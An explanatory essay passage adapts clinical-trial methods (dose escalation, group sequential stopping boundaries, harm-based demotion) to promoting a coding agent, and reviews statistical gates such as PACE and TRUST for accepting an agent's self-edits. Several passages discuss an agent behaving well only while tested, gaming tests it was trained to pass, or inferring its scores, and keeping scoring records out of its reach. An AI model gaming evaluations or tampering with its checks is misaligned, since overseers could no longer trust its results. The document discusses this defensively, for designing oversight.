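A test on six patients can't do much better. Six tasks would be far too few to test an agent, whose serious failures ought to be much rarer. If an agent failed one task in 100, the rule would raise its limits 99.9% of the time. A company could still copy the small first group, the fixed wait, and a written rule for when to raise the limits and when to stop.

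The 3+3 rule also does not use results from other doses. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method in 1990 to fix this. It uses the results from all patients so far to fit a single curve relating dose to toxicity. The next patient gets the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to a target.

Suppose, for example, that there are four doses, the target is 30%, and only two curves are possible, which the statisticians consider equally likely. On the steep curve, the doses harm 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of patients. On the gentle curve, they harm 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Three patients take dose 2 and none reacts badly. That result has a 34% chance on the steep curve (0.7³) and a 73% chance on the gentle one (0.9³), so the probability of the steep curve drops from 50% to 32%. The estimate for dose 3 is now 0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 20%, or about 30%, so the next patient gets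 dose 3. If one of the three patients had reacted badly, the probability of the steep curve would have risen to 64% and the estimate for dose 3 to 39%. Dose 2, at 23%, would then have been closer to the target, so the next patient would have received dose 2.

Later designs add protection against overdoses or simplify the arithmetic. Escalation with overdose control, from 1998, rules out any dose that has more than a set chance, often 25%, of exceeding the maximum tolerable dose. The Bayesian optimal interval design, from 2015, doesn't require fitting a curve of toxicity against dose. If the target rate of bad reactions is 30%, the trial raises the dose when at most 23.6% of patients at the current dose have reacted badly, lowers it when at least 35.9% have, and otherwise keeps it the same.

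For the coding agent, the "dose" could be the share of live tickets it handles or the cap on its refunds. Risk probably rises fairly smoothly with either, so results at a low setting give some indication of the risk at the next one up. A dose-response curve is much less useful for a permission that an agent either has or lacks, such as deleting databases.

Cancer researchers used to treat the highest tolerable dose as the right one. In 2021 the FDA started Project Optimus to change this, because many newer drugs work about as well at lower doses, with fewer side effects. A company could make the same mistake by giving an agent as much autonomy as it can handle. If a refund cap of $50 covers 95% of tickets, raising it to $200 adds risk and saves little work.

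### Why early looks raise the error

People running a long test want to see the results before it ends, and software companies usually have them on a dashboard. Stopping the test because those results look good is a problem.

Suppose a drug has no effect and statisticians test it at the 5% level. A single test at the end of the trial gives a false positive 5% of the time. If they test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%, because a large enough random difference between the treated and untreated groups at any of those points will produce one. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), along with 8% for two tests, 19% for ten and 25% for twenty. Five separate experiments would give 23%. Five tests within one trial give less because each test includes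 the data from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree.

The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false positive over the whole trial stays at 5%. Trials that do this are called group sequential trials. Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look in 1977, and O'Brien and Fleming proposed one in 1979 that starts very high and falls. The table gives both for five looks. The z-value is the number of standard errors between the observed result and the result expected from a useless drug. A single test requires a z-value of 1.96.

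| Look | Pocock: z needed | Pocock: p-value | O'Brien-Fleming: z needed | O'Brien-Fleming: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The O'Brien-Fleming values are z = 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k. Pocock's boundary makes an early finish more likely but the final test harder to pass. With O'Brien-Fleming, the final test is almost as easy to pass as in a trial with no early looks. According to FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), a single halfway look with this boundary cuts the expected size of a trial by roughly 15% if the drug works as well as its makers hoped. The same guidance cites PARADIGM-HF, a heart failure trial with looks planned after a third, a half and two thirds of the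 expected deaths and hospital admissions. The drug crossed the boundary at the third look, and the trial stopped.

Both methods fix the number and spacing of looks beforehand. Lan and DeMets relaxed this in 1983 with alpha spending (alpha is the statisticians' letter for the permitted error). The planners choose a curve that shows how much of the error they may have spent by each point in the trial. Whenever a look takes place, a computer works out the bar that keeps the total on the curve. For a total of 2.5%, a Pocock-type curve is

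spent(t) = 2.5% × ln(1 + 1.718t)

where t is the fraction of the data collected so far. Halfway through, it has spent 1.55 percentage points. An O'Brien-Fleming-type curve has spent only 0.15 by then, so nearly all of the allowance remains for the end.

A company can therefore check the results after 700 tickets instead of 800 because of a public holiday, but not because the agent is close to passing. Choosing the time based on the results raises the error rate again, and the FDA gives almost exactly this example of misuse. E-values, a running measure of evidence that staff can check at any time, avoid the scheduling problem.

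### A boundary for the last promotion

Suppose the coding agent is in its third stage, and reviewers record whether each ticket needs a correction. The company will consider removing the reviewers if the true correction rate is below 5%. It plans to review 2,000 tickets, checking the results after every 400, and accepts a 2.5% chance of promoting an agent whose true rate is 5% or more. The values in the table above apply directly, because a two-sided 5% test allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction.

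After n tickets, an agent right at the threshold would average 0.05n corrections, with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 × n). To pass at look k, the agent must have no more than

0.05n − z × √(0.05 × 0.95 × n)

corrections, where z is the value for that look.

| Tickets reviewed | Average at a 5% rate | Most allowed, O'Brien-Fleming | Most allowed, Pocock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 0 | 9 |
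| 800 | 40 | 20 | 25 |
| 1,200 | 60 | 40 | 41 |
| 1,600 | 80 | 60 | 58 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 80 | 76 |

In the O'Brien-Fleming column, the limit at every look is 20 corrections fewer than an agent at the threshold would average. After 2,000 tickets the limit is 80, the same as for a single test at that point, so adding the four early looks makes the final test almost no harder to pass.

An agent with a true rate of 2.5% has about a 56% chance of passing by the second look under this boundary, and about a 97% chance by the third. Under Pocock's boundary, it has slightly under a 50% chance of passing after only 400 tickets. The slower boundary seems better here, because we learn so little about everything else from reviewing 400 tickets.

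That is a general problem with stopping early. The FDA warns that stopping a trial early for success leaves fewer patients to provide safety data. If the agent passes after 800 tickets without a serious failure, the company can conclude from the 3/n bound only that serious failures are rarer than about 1 in 267. It still needs its 30,000 clean tasks to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. It can run most of those as replays, so an early pass saves reviewers' time without weakening that requirement.

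An early pass also overstates the agent's reliability, because the test tends to stop when the agent has been lucky. If the agent passes with 18 corrections in 800 tickets, its true correction rate is probably somewhat higher than the observed 2.25%, so the company shouldn't rely on that figure when deciding how many people to keep for repairs.

Some tests should end early because the agent has almost no chance of passing, which is known as stopping for futility. Suppose the agent has needed 40 corrections in the first 800 tickets and can pass only if it needs at most 40 more in the remaining 1,200. At its current 5% rate, it would need 60 more on average, and its chance of passing would be under 1%. The reviewers' time would be better spent on a repaired version.

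Futility rules can be binding or non-binding. If a trial must stop when it crosses the futility limit, planners can lower the threshold for success slightly, because stopping prevents some false positives from lucky late recoveries. But if they lower the threshold and then continue past the limit, the error calculation no longer holds. The FDA would probably treat such a trial as a failure, whatever its final result. A company under pressure to ship should use non-binding rules and keep the stricter success threshold, so that one manager's decision to continue can't invalidate the test.

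### Stopping and demoting on harm

The evidence needed for a demotion should be weaker than the evidence needed for a promotion, because the two mistakes have different costs. Let q be the probability that the agent is unfit, L the loss from leaving an unfit agent in place, and C the cost of sidelining a fit one. Leaving the agent in place costs qL on average, and demoting it costs (1 − q)C. Demotion is cheaper when

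q > C / (C + L)

If L is 20 times C, the company should demote the agent once the probability that it is unfit exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. By the same arithmetic, the company should promote the agent only when it is more than about 95% confident that the agent is fit.

The Women's Health Initiative, a trial of hormone therapy in 16,608 women, used a similar asymmetry. Its monitors applied a 2.5% error level to the boundary for benefit and a looser 5% level to the boundaries for harm. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Rossouw et al., 2002) reported that the trial stopped after an average of 5.2 of its planned 8.5 years because breast cancer had crossed its harm boundary and a combined index of illnesses and deaths also pointed to net harm.

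The Rotavirus Efficacy and Safety Trial is even closer to the coding agent's problem. In 1998 the FDA approved an earlier vaccine, RotaShield, after trials in which about 10,000 infants received it. Its maker withdrew it the following year because it could cause intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants. Trials of that size could hardly have ruled out such a risk, since even zero cases among 10,000 infants would be consistent with a rate of 3 in 10,000. The later trial, which tested the next vaccine, allowed for up to 100,000 infants, according to the FDA. Monitors checked for harm as each case came in, but the vaccine could pass only after at least 60,000 infants had taken part.

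Continuing a trial while investigating a serious failure can put more people at risk. In January 2016, a volunteer in a phase 1 trial in Rennes, France, went to hospital on a Sunday evening after taking the experimental drug BIA 10-2474. The others in his group received their next dose on Monday morning, before doctors had worked out what was wrong with him. He died, and several of the others needed hospital treatment. An agent should likewise be stopped automatically after a serious failure, before anyone investigates the cause.

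A harm rule is also worth having when nobody expects harm. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. The planners of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial at first intended to test only for benefit. They enrolled patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed, so the treatment appeared to be working by that measure. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. An agent's falling correction rate could be misleading in the same way if its remaining mistakes were becoming more serious.

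The argument against a very sensitive stopping rule is that it will often demote good agents. Suppose the company demotes the agent after one serious failure in a stage of 10,000 tasks. An excellent agent, with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, would still have about a 10% chance of demotion during the stage. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would almost certainly be demoted, typically within the first thousand tasks or so. The risk of demoting a good agent seems acceptable when the rule protects customer data.

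For ordinary mistakes, the company can wait for a pattern. Suppose staff check 200 randomly chosen tickets a month in stage 4 and demote the agent if ten or more (5%) needed correction. An agent with a true correction rate of 7.5% would have about a 94% chance of demotion in a given month, while a good agent, at 2.5%, would have a 3% chance. Over twelve monthly checks, however, the good agent's chance of at least one false alarm grows to about 31%. The company can accept that if demotion means only a few weeks of renewed review, but if it means starting again from the first stage, staff will look for reasons not to demote the agent.

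A demoted agent should have to requalify after it is patched. The FDA can place a clinical hold on a trial, which stops dosing until the sponsor has answered the agency's safety concerns. The coding company could likewise keep the agent at the lower level until the company has found and fixed the cause of the failure, frozen the repaired version, and confirmed that it passes the full promotion test again. Tickets from before the repair wouldn't count towards the criterion that the agent had failed.

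### What regulators ask of a trial that can change course

A trial has an adaptive design if its plan allows changes in response to the results so far, such as stopping early, enlarging the trial, or dropping a dose. FDA expects the sponsor to control the chance of a wrong conclusion, produce reliable estimates, and keep the conduct of the trial sound. Above all, it expects the sponsor to specify the whole design beforehand, including the number and timing of interim analyses, the statistical method, and the exact rule for each change. FDA's guidance isn't legally binding, but the agency may not accept a trial that doesn't follow it.

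Researchers are expected to fix a trial's rules in advance because, for many kinds of change, no valid correction exists once the data are in. Resizing a trial based on its interim result can more than double the false-positive rate if the analysts then run an ordinary test.

The rules leave some room for judgment. The plan can name reasons for departing from it, such as an unexpected side effect, provided that the statistics remain valid if someone does. It can also use unusual methods. PREVAIL II, a trial of the Ebola treatment ZMapp, allowed investigators to check the results after every two patients once each group had at least 12. The planners required a 97.5% probability that ZMapp reduced deaths. When the epidemic faded and the trial ended, the probability was 91.2%, and the investigators reported that ZMapp had not met the threshold, although it appeared beneficial. A company with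 a promising agent and a launch date will face the same temptation to accept a result that falls just short.

For complicated trial plans, the FDA recommends simulation. Statisticians simulate many trials of a drug that has no effect and count how often they would wrongly conclude that it works. With 100,000 simulated trials, they can measure a 2.5% error rate to within about 0.1 percentage points. The coding company can do this in an afternoon, using simulated agents whose failure rates it sets.

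The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree on common standards, is preparing worldwide guidance. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) requires sponsors to list possible changes to a trial in its protocol, or written plan, before the trial begins. ICH advises sponsors to keep changes few and simple in trials meant to confirm that a drug works, and generally prefers non-binding futility rules.

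The ICH draft warns that if a trial gives a treatment to more new patients as its results improve, it can produce false positives when conditions change over time. The same can happen in a staged rollout. Suppose a company gives its agent 100 of January's 1,000 tickets and 900 of February's 1,000, and its staff handle the rest. January's tickets are hard, and the agent and the staff both fail on 20% of them. February's are easy, and both fail on 5%. Over the two months, the agent fails on 65 of its 1,000 tickets and the staff on 185 of theirs. The staff seem to fail nearly three times as often, although the two did equally well in each month. To avoid this, the company should compare them month by month and change the agent's share only at a few planned points.

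ICH is also concerned that changes to a trial can reveal its interim results, which normally only an independent monitoring committee and its statisticians see. If a trial grows according to a known formula, anyone who learns the new size can work out the interim result. In its draft, ICH suggests keeping the details of the rule in a confidential document and using rules with only a few possible outcomes, so that each outcome reveals little. An agent that learned both the promotion rule and the date of its promotion could make the same inference about its own scores.

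E20 was still a draft in mid-2026. ICH's members endorsed the text for consultation in June 2025, and the FDA published it in the United States that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), labeled "Not for implementation". Drug companies objected to having to justify an adaptive design when a conventional one needs less explanation, as Eglovitch reported in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (2026). Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) reports that the June 2026 assembly adopted only an annex on good clinical practice and scheduled its next meeting for November. Until ICH adopts a final text, existing regional guidance remains valid, including the FDA's from 2019.

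### Where a drug and an agent differ

A drug keeps the same active ingredient from its first trial to its sale. Makers of biological drugs sometimes change their manufacturing process during development, and regulators then expect evidence that the old and new products are comparable. The coding agent, by contrast, might rewrite its own harness between ticket 900 and ticket 901, and the boundary in the table would then be applied to the combined results of two different agents.

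The company can solve this by freezing the agent during the test. At 200 tickets a day, 2,000 reviewed tickets take ten days, which seems bearable, but a stage of 10,000 tasks takes fifty days. Few companies will want to go without any improvements for that long. If they allow changes, each one needs its own check, and a series of changes that each look harmless can still add up to a decline. Trial statisticians call this bio-creep.

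A drug also can't change its effects because it is being tested, so when three patients tolerate a low dose, that is evidence about the drug. An agent that recognised the test might work carefully only until the 2,000 tickets were done. In medicine, only people react to the trial in this way, such as investigators who lose heart after seeing poor interim results, and the main defence is to keep those results from them.

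Much of trial regulation exists because the people who sell a drug have a stake in the result. The drug itself has no stake, but training that rewards an AI agent for passing tests can teach it to pass them in ways the testers didn't intend, whether or not it can want a promotion. The company then has to guard against both its own product team and the agent, and medical practice offers tested methods only for the product team.

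Finally, the boundaries assume roughly independent results. Patients come close to this, although statisticians do correct for patients who share a hospital. Tickets are much more alike. Suppose the 2,000 tickets come in batches of 20, each about the same piece of software, with a correlation of 0.05 between results in the same batch. The variance of the total then grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. At the last look alone, an agent at the 5% threshold would pass about 7% of the time, compared with 2% for independent tickets. To restore the intended error rate, the company would need about 3,900 tickets in batches of the same size and would have to recalculate the pass marks.

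## Testing whether a self-modification may stay

A company that lets its coding agent edit itself during a stage has to decide, perhaps twenty times a day, whether to keep an edit. The methods for deciding differ in how much evidence they require and which errors they limit.

### From proof to statistical evidence

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003), follows the strictest rule, which requires a proof that a change helps. The machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with a set of axioms and searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would increase its utility, a formal measure of success that the user chooses. The proof must also show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for another rewrite. On this basis, Schmidhuber claims that every rewrite is globally optimal.

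The obstacle is the axioms, and a better theorem prover wouldn't help much if nobody can write them down. According to Schmidhuber's later essay *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), the axioms describe the hardware, the original software and whatever is known about the environment. For the coding agent, they would have to cover how a changed sentence in the prompt affects a model with billions of weights, and what tickets customers will send next month. Axioms can include probabilities, so uncertainty alone isn't the problem. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty to obtaining the right model and proof for a complex learning system.

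Wu and colleagues replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical certificate. The certificate is evidence, with a stated chance of error, that the candidate scores higher than the incumbent on a chosen measure. This is a much weaker claim because it covers one score on one kind of task, whereas the proof accounts for everything the machine will do afterwards.

### Why "keep it if the score rose" goes wrong

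Most self-improving agents run the modified version on a small set of test tasks and keep it, without a certificate, if it scores higher than the current version. Researchers call this rule greedy acceptance.

An edit might make the coding agent neither better nor worse overall but still change the result on 8 of 40 test tasks. If each of the eight changes is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the edited agent will score higher than the original 36% of the time. Over 30 such edits, with fresh runs of both versions each time, the company would keep about 11 and log them as improvements.

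*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to a researcher testing many hypotheses on one dataset and keeping whichever reach significance. Repeatedly checking the results of a drug trial creates the same problem, except that here the agent being tested also changes between checks.

Greedy acceptance also inflates the agent's own score. The best of several noisy results tends to be a lucky one, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. In each of 20 rounds, a model wrote four new versions and kept the best if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang then scored the final version on 600 tasks not used in the selection. The model's own score was 13 to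 20 points too high when it used the same 16 tasks to choose in every round, and 1 to 5 points with 256 tasks.

The error matters most when there is little room to improve. Hu and Tang also gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, a competent instruction to start from and 16 tasks to choose with. The scores it used to choose rose by 12.5 points on question classification and 14.1 on bank queries. On held-out tasks, its accuracy fell by 2.2 points on question classification and did not change on bank queries.

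A company can check whether the agent has improved overall with fairly little testing, by scoring the original and latest versions on 64 tasks that it never uses to choose edits. In Hu and Tang's runs, this removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. The comparison doesn't show which edits to keep.

### Testing by betting

PACE, which stands for Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation, turns each decision into a betting game:

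1. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same task, so that neither benefits from getting easier tasks.
2. If both succeed or both fail, ignore the task.
3. Start with a wealth of 1 and bet half of it on the candidate each time. If the candidate succeeds where the incumbent fails, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If the reverse happens, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, keep the incumbent.

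If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it is at most as likely to win an untied task as to lose it. On average, a bet then multiplies the wealth by at most

0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1

If the candidate is no better, the game is fair at best, so a large gain is evidence that it is better. The running wealth is an e-value. Seven straight wins bring it to 1.5⁷, or about 17.1, and an eighth brings it to 25.6, which is enough. Losses raise the number of wins needed.

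| Losses so far | Wins needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |

The threshold is 20 because a fair game gives at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. If 1,000 gamblers each bring $1 to a fair game, can't go into debt, and go home if they reach $20, the group should end with about $1,000, because a fair game neither creates nor destroys money on average. If more than 50 gamblers reached $20 on average, they alone would hold more than $1,000, and nobody else could have a negative balance to offset the excess. So on average at most 50 of the 1,000, or 5%, reach $20.

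Ville called his result the theorem of gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022). It rests on the fact that a gambler can't make a fair game profitable by choosing when to quit, which *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) also explains in gambling terms. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that the result needs no restriction on when the gambler stops, because the gambler's wealth can't fall below zero.

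The company's staff can therefore check the wealth after every task and stop whenever they like, without the planned spending curve that a drug trial needs. But they need more evidence than if they had fixed the number of tasks in advance. If they had committed to exactly five untied tasks, five straight wins would have been enough, since a fair coin lands heads five times in a row only 3% of the time.

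Testing also takes more work than the number of untied tasks suggests. If the two versions of the coding agent get different results on one ticket in ten, finding eight untied tickets requires running both versions on about 80 tickets.

Betting half the wealth each time suits large improvements better than small ones. One win and one loss leave the gambler with 0.75 of the starting wealth, so a candidate has to win more than 63% of untied tasks for its wealth to tend to grow. A candidate that wins 80% typically reaches a wealth of 20 after about 16 untied tasks. A candidate that wins 60% is also better than the incumbent, but its wealth tends to shrink, and it passes only by luck. If it bet one fifth of its wealth instead, it would typically pass after about 150 untied tasks. The company doesn't know in advance how good a candidate is, so it has to size the bet for the smallest improvement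 it cares about.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also uses paired results to judge edits, here to an agent's skills (saved instructions for particular jobs). Its gate keeps the current version unless the edited version's advantage is unlikely to be noise.

### Keeping the test honest

The 5% limit applies to one candidate that the company fixed before it saw the test results. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee no longer holds if the company chooses the best of several candidates on the test tasks or reuses the tasks from round to round. Choosing among candidates makes a lucky pass more likely, just as choosing among measures does, and reusing tasks leads later edits to fit those particular tasks. ZayxShawn's own experiments reused 40 tasks in every round, so the guarantee for a single candidate doesn't strictly cover the whole process.

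The company can avoid this problem by keeping separate tasks for choosing and for testing, as in Lonkar's procedure. It can also draw a new random sample from a large fixed pool for each test, which Wu and colleagues show to be valid even if some tasks come up again. The certificate then applies only to tickets in that pool. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) proves that a company can reuse one set for many decisions if the agent learns only whether each candidate passed, never the scores or the tasks. Even a pass or fail result reveals a little, so a reused set has to be larger.

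Wu and colleagues also require the company to permanently record, before opening each test, the share of the error budget that the test will use. Failed and interrupted tests count against the budget. Otherwise, someone could restart the program after a bad result and get a fresh budget. The records and the scoring code have to be out of the agent's reach.

### Three limits on false acceptances

PACE limits the chance of a false acceptance to 5% per decision, but it doesn't limit the total number of false acceptances. If the coding agent proposed 20 useless edits a day, PACE could accept one of them daily on average.

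The Statistical Gödel Machine, the procedure of Wu and colleagues, limits the chance of making even one false acceptance over the whole run. It divides a total error budget among the attempts, and one way to do so gives attempt number k a share of

0.05 / [k(k + 1)]

These shares add up to less than 5% however many attempts there are. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the fractions for n attempts sum to (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + … + (1/n − 1/(n + 1)). The middle terms cancel, leaving 1 − 1/(n + 1), which is less than 1. The chance of at least one false acceptance can't exceed the sum of the chances for the separate attempts, so it also stays below 5%.

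A candidate needs wealth equal to 1 divided by its share of the budget. The table shows how this rule would change PACE's game, which otherwise requires eight straight wins every time.

| Attempt | Error allowed | Wealth needed | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 20 | 0.012% | 8,400 | 23 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 31 |

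The extra requirement is manageable even at the hundredth attempt for an edit that wins nearly every untied task, but an edit that wins only slightly more often than it loses may need more tasks than the company has.

TRUST, the method in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026), limits the share of accepted changes that are harmful, so it can accept some harmful changes if it also accepts enough harmless ones. A change counts as harmful only if it lowers the true score by at least a set margin. In the main experiments, the margin was 10 points and the limit was 30%.

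TRUST becomes less strict as it accepts more of the agent's changes. If the 30% error budget is split equally over 30 rounds, the first round has an error allowance of 1% and therefore a wealth threshold of 100. Each accepted change adds one percentage point to the allowance of later rounds, because one mistake among five accepted changes is a smaller share than one among two. After four acceptances, the allowance is 5% and the threshold is 20. A language model can give promising candidates more of the budget, as long as it does so before the test. The error limit holds even if the model allocates the budget poorly, because the model can only redistribute it.

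| Method | Error it limits | What the limit permits |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | A false acceptance in one decision | About one in every 20 useless candidates |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | Any false acceptance in the whole run | A 5% chance of one or more, however long the run |
| TRUST | The average share of accepted changes that are harmful | Up to 30%, counting only losses of 10 points or more |

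PACE's limit seems enough for an edit that staff can undo in seconds. The whole-run limit makes more sense for changes that are hard to reverse, such as new weights that will shape all later training. TRUST's limit suits a long series of small harness edits, but a 10-point margin would be far too large for any measure of damage to customer data.

### How the three methods performed

ZayxShawn tested PACE on frozen Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, which is very small by current standards. The agents could edit only their own prompts. In the controlled setting, ZayxShawn planted one harmful instruction in the prompt, so deleting it was a known, large improvement. The models chose edits using 40 school mathematics problems, and ZayxShawn checked every accepted edit on 120 others. Over five runs for each of two models, greedy acceptance kept about three edits per run, and 30% to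 42% of them did not improve results on the check. PACE kept only the one real improvement in every run. With the larger model, greedy acceptance also gained less than PACE on average, 54 points compared with 74, because a few runs kept a damaging edit.

In another setting, the agents' answers varied from run to run and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run, 72% to 100% of them false, and the smallest model's score fell by about 5 points. PACE kept fewer than one edit per run.

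These results are good evidence against greedy acceptance on small, noisy tests, but weaker evidence for PACE, because a simple paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about equally well in both settings. The planted improvement was also so large that almost any test would have detected it, and when there was no improvement to find, a gate that rejected every change would have made no mistakes.

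The main simulation of the Statistical Gödel Machine uses a program that estimates the areas under 36 mathematical curves, with no AI model involved. The program's "self-modification" is a change in the number of slices it cuts each area into. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds at each of two required levels of accuracy. When the only check was a quick screening on eight tasks, the program made at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of runs at the looser level and in none at the stricter level. The full procedure allowed no such changes at either level, but neither did testing each change separately at 5% significance, which needed fewer evaluations.

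A further simulation mixed helpful, useless and harmful changes. Between 0.15% and 0.20% of runs had at least one false acceptance under the whole-run limit, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% under the per-decision limit. Nearly all the difference came from changes that had no effect, so the stricter whole-run limit prevented very little harm. It also lowered final scores in all four versions of the simulation.

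Wu and colleagues tried the procedure on one real learning system, an image classifier that could change its training settings. The first change raised accuracy by 11.9 points over 25,000 test draws, and the gate accepted it. The second made almost no difference, and the gate rejected it. These decisions show that the procedure works in practice, but two are too few to establish an error rate. The two decisions also used 3.3 of the 5 percentage points in the budget.

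TRUST had the most realistic test bed. Gao and colleagues let agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash edit their reasoning, memory, routing and workflow while answering questions about documents or writing code. They tested each model on three benchmarks, with five runs of 30 rounds per benchmark. The share of accepted changes that didn't improve the held-out score fell from 45.59% under greedy acceptance to 2.78% under TRUST. That is far below the mathematically guaranteed limit of 30%, even though it counts every change that failed to help, which is a stricter definition of failure than the guarantee uses.

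PACE accepted an even smaller share of such changes in the same experiment, about 1.1%, so TRUST's advantage over PACE comes from the improvements it keeps. TRUST gained 24.8 points on average and PACE 22.4. Greedy acceptance gained 23.6, almost as much as TRUST, because its large gains outweighed its mistakes, even though nearly half of the changes it accepted were useless or worse. However, its agents lost an average of 5 points from their best level to a later low, compared with 0.05 under TRUST, which matters if customers are using every version.

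The two gates based on the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three changes in 60 runs, partly because of the whole-run limit and partly because of the tests that Gao and colleagues paired with it. One test uses Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that makes few assumptions and so needs a lot of data. Even with all 200 validation tasks and a 2.5% error allowance, this test would require a measured gain of about 19 points. A betting test would have needed less evidence for the same protection.

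### What caution costs

Every gate trades false acceptances against missed improvements. A gate that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance, and the agent never improves.

Small improvements are the most likely to be wrongly rejected. Wu and colleagues considered a candidate that wins 55% of comparisons when the company can run at most 512 of them. With a 5% error allowance, their test accepts this candidate 29% of the time. At the tenth attempt under the whole-run budget, it does so only 4.6% of the time. A better test would help somewhat, but with the tenth attempt's error allowance and 512 comparisons, no test could accept the candidate more than 14.6% of the time.

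Bad proposals use up the budget too. If an agent suggests 19 poor edits before a good one, the good one must meet the threshold for the twentieth attempt. Quick screening helps because candidates that fail it never reach a formal test and so don't count against the budget. The company could also start a new 5% budget every quarter, but the 5% limit would then apply only within each quarter, and the chance of at least one false acceptance over five years could reach 64%.

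Over a long enough run, progress can stop. Wu and colleagues prove that if the amount of evidence in each test has a fixed limit, the expected number of accepted changes is finite even over an endless run. Their bound is too large to help predict when the changes will end, since it has more than 150 digits for 512 comparisons per test. A company can avoid this limit by gathering more evidence per test as the run goes on, but checking then takes steadily more work.

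Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, show how the checking rule itself can cap performance. Their basic rule approves a change only if its gains on previously failed tasks outweigh the losses it might have caused on previously successful ones. It charges every candidate for the largest loss allowed, whether or not the loss occurred, and adds a further charge for measurement error. The agent's success rate must therefore stay below

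1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε

for the rule to approve anything. Here Z is the current failure rate, δ is the average change allowed on successful tasks, and ε is the combined measurement error.

If a coding agent fails 10% of its tickets, with δ at 5% and ε at 6%, the ceiling is 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.06, or 89.5%. The agent already succeeds 90% of the time, so the rule can't approve any further improvement, even a perfect repair of every remaining fault. Cai and colleagues avoid this ceiling with a rule that measures each candidate's actual losses and counts only those, plus measurement error, against it.

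Checking an improvement still takes more test runs as the agent approaches perfection, because the remaining improvements are smaller. In the worst case, the number of runs grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the gap between the agent's success rate and 100%. Going from 98% to 99% success would then at least double the minimum number of runs needed to check the next improvement.

Their experiment on DS-1000, a benchmark of data science programming problems, suggests that a careful gate can miss many improvements. Agents made 288 proposals, and only two passed validation. On a separate audit, between 26% and 39% of the proposals met the target, depending on how the agents had generated them. Those percentages are very uncertain, with one interval running from 14% to 65%. The target was also loose enough that a proposal could meet it and still lose more on previously solved tasks than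 it gained on previously failed ones. One rejected proposal gives stronger evidence of a missed improvement. It had a measured gain of 14.6 points on failed tasks, but with only 48 validation tasks the lower bound was 3.8, below the required 5. Later runs supported a gain of at least 5.5 points, which the company would have needed more test tasks to recognize during validation.

How strict should the gate be, then? Hu and Tang give a formula for the bar that maximizes the expected gain from one decision. Let μ be the average effect of a proposal, s the standard deviation of those effects, and e the standard deviation of the measurement error. If the errors are independent, the company should accept a candidate when its measured gain exceeds

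−μ × e² / s²

If the typical edit lowers the score by 2 points, the effects of edits have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the measurement has a standard error of 4 points, an edit needs a measured gain of about 3.6 points to stay. With a quarter as many test tasks, the standard error doubles and the required gain rises to about 14 points. The worse an agent's past proposals, the more evidence its next one should need.

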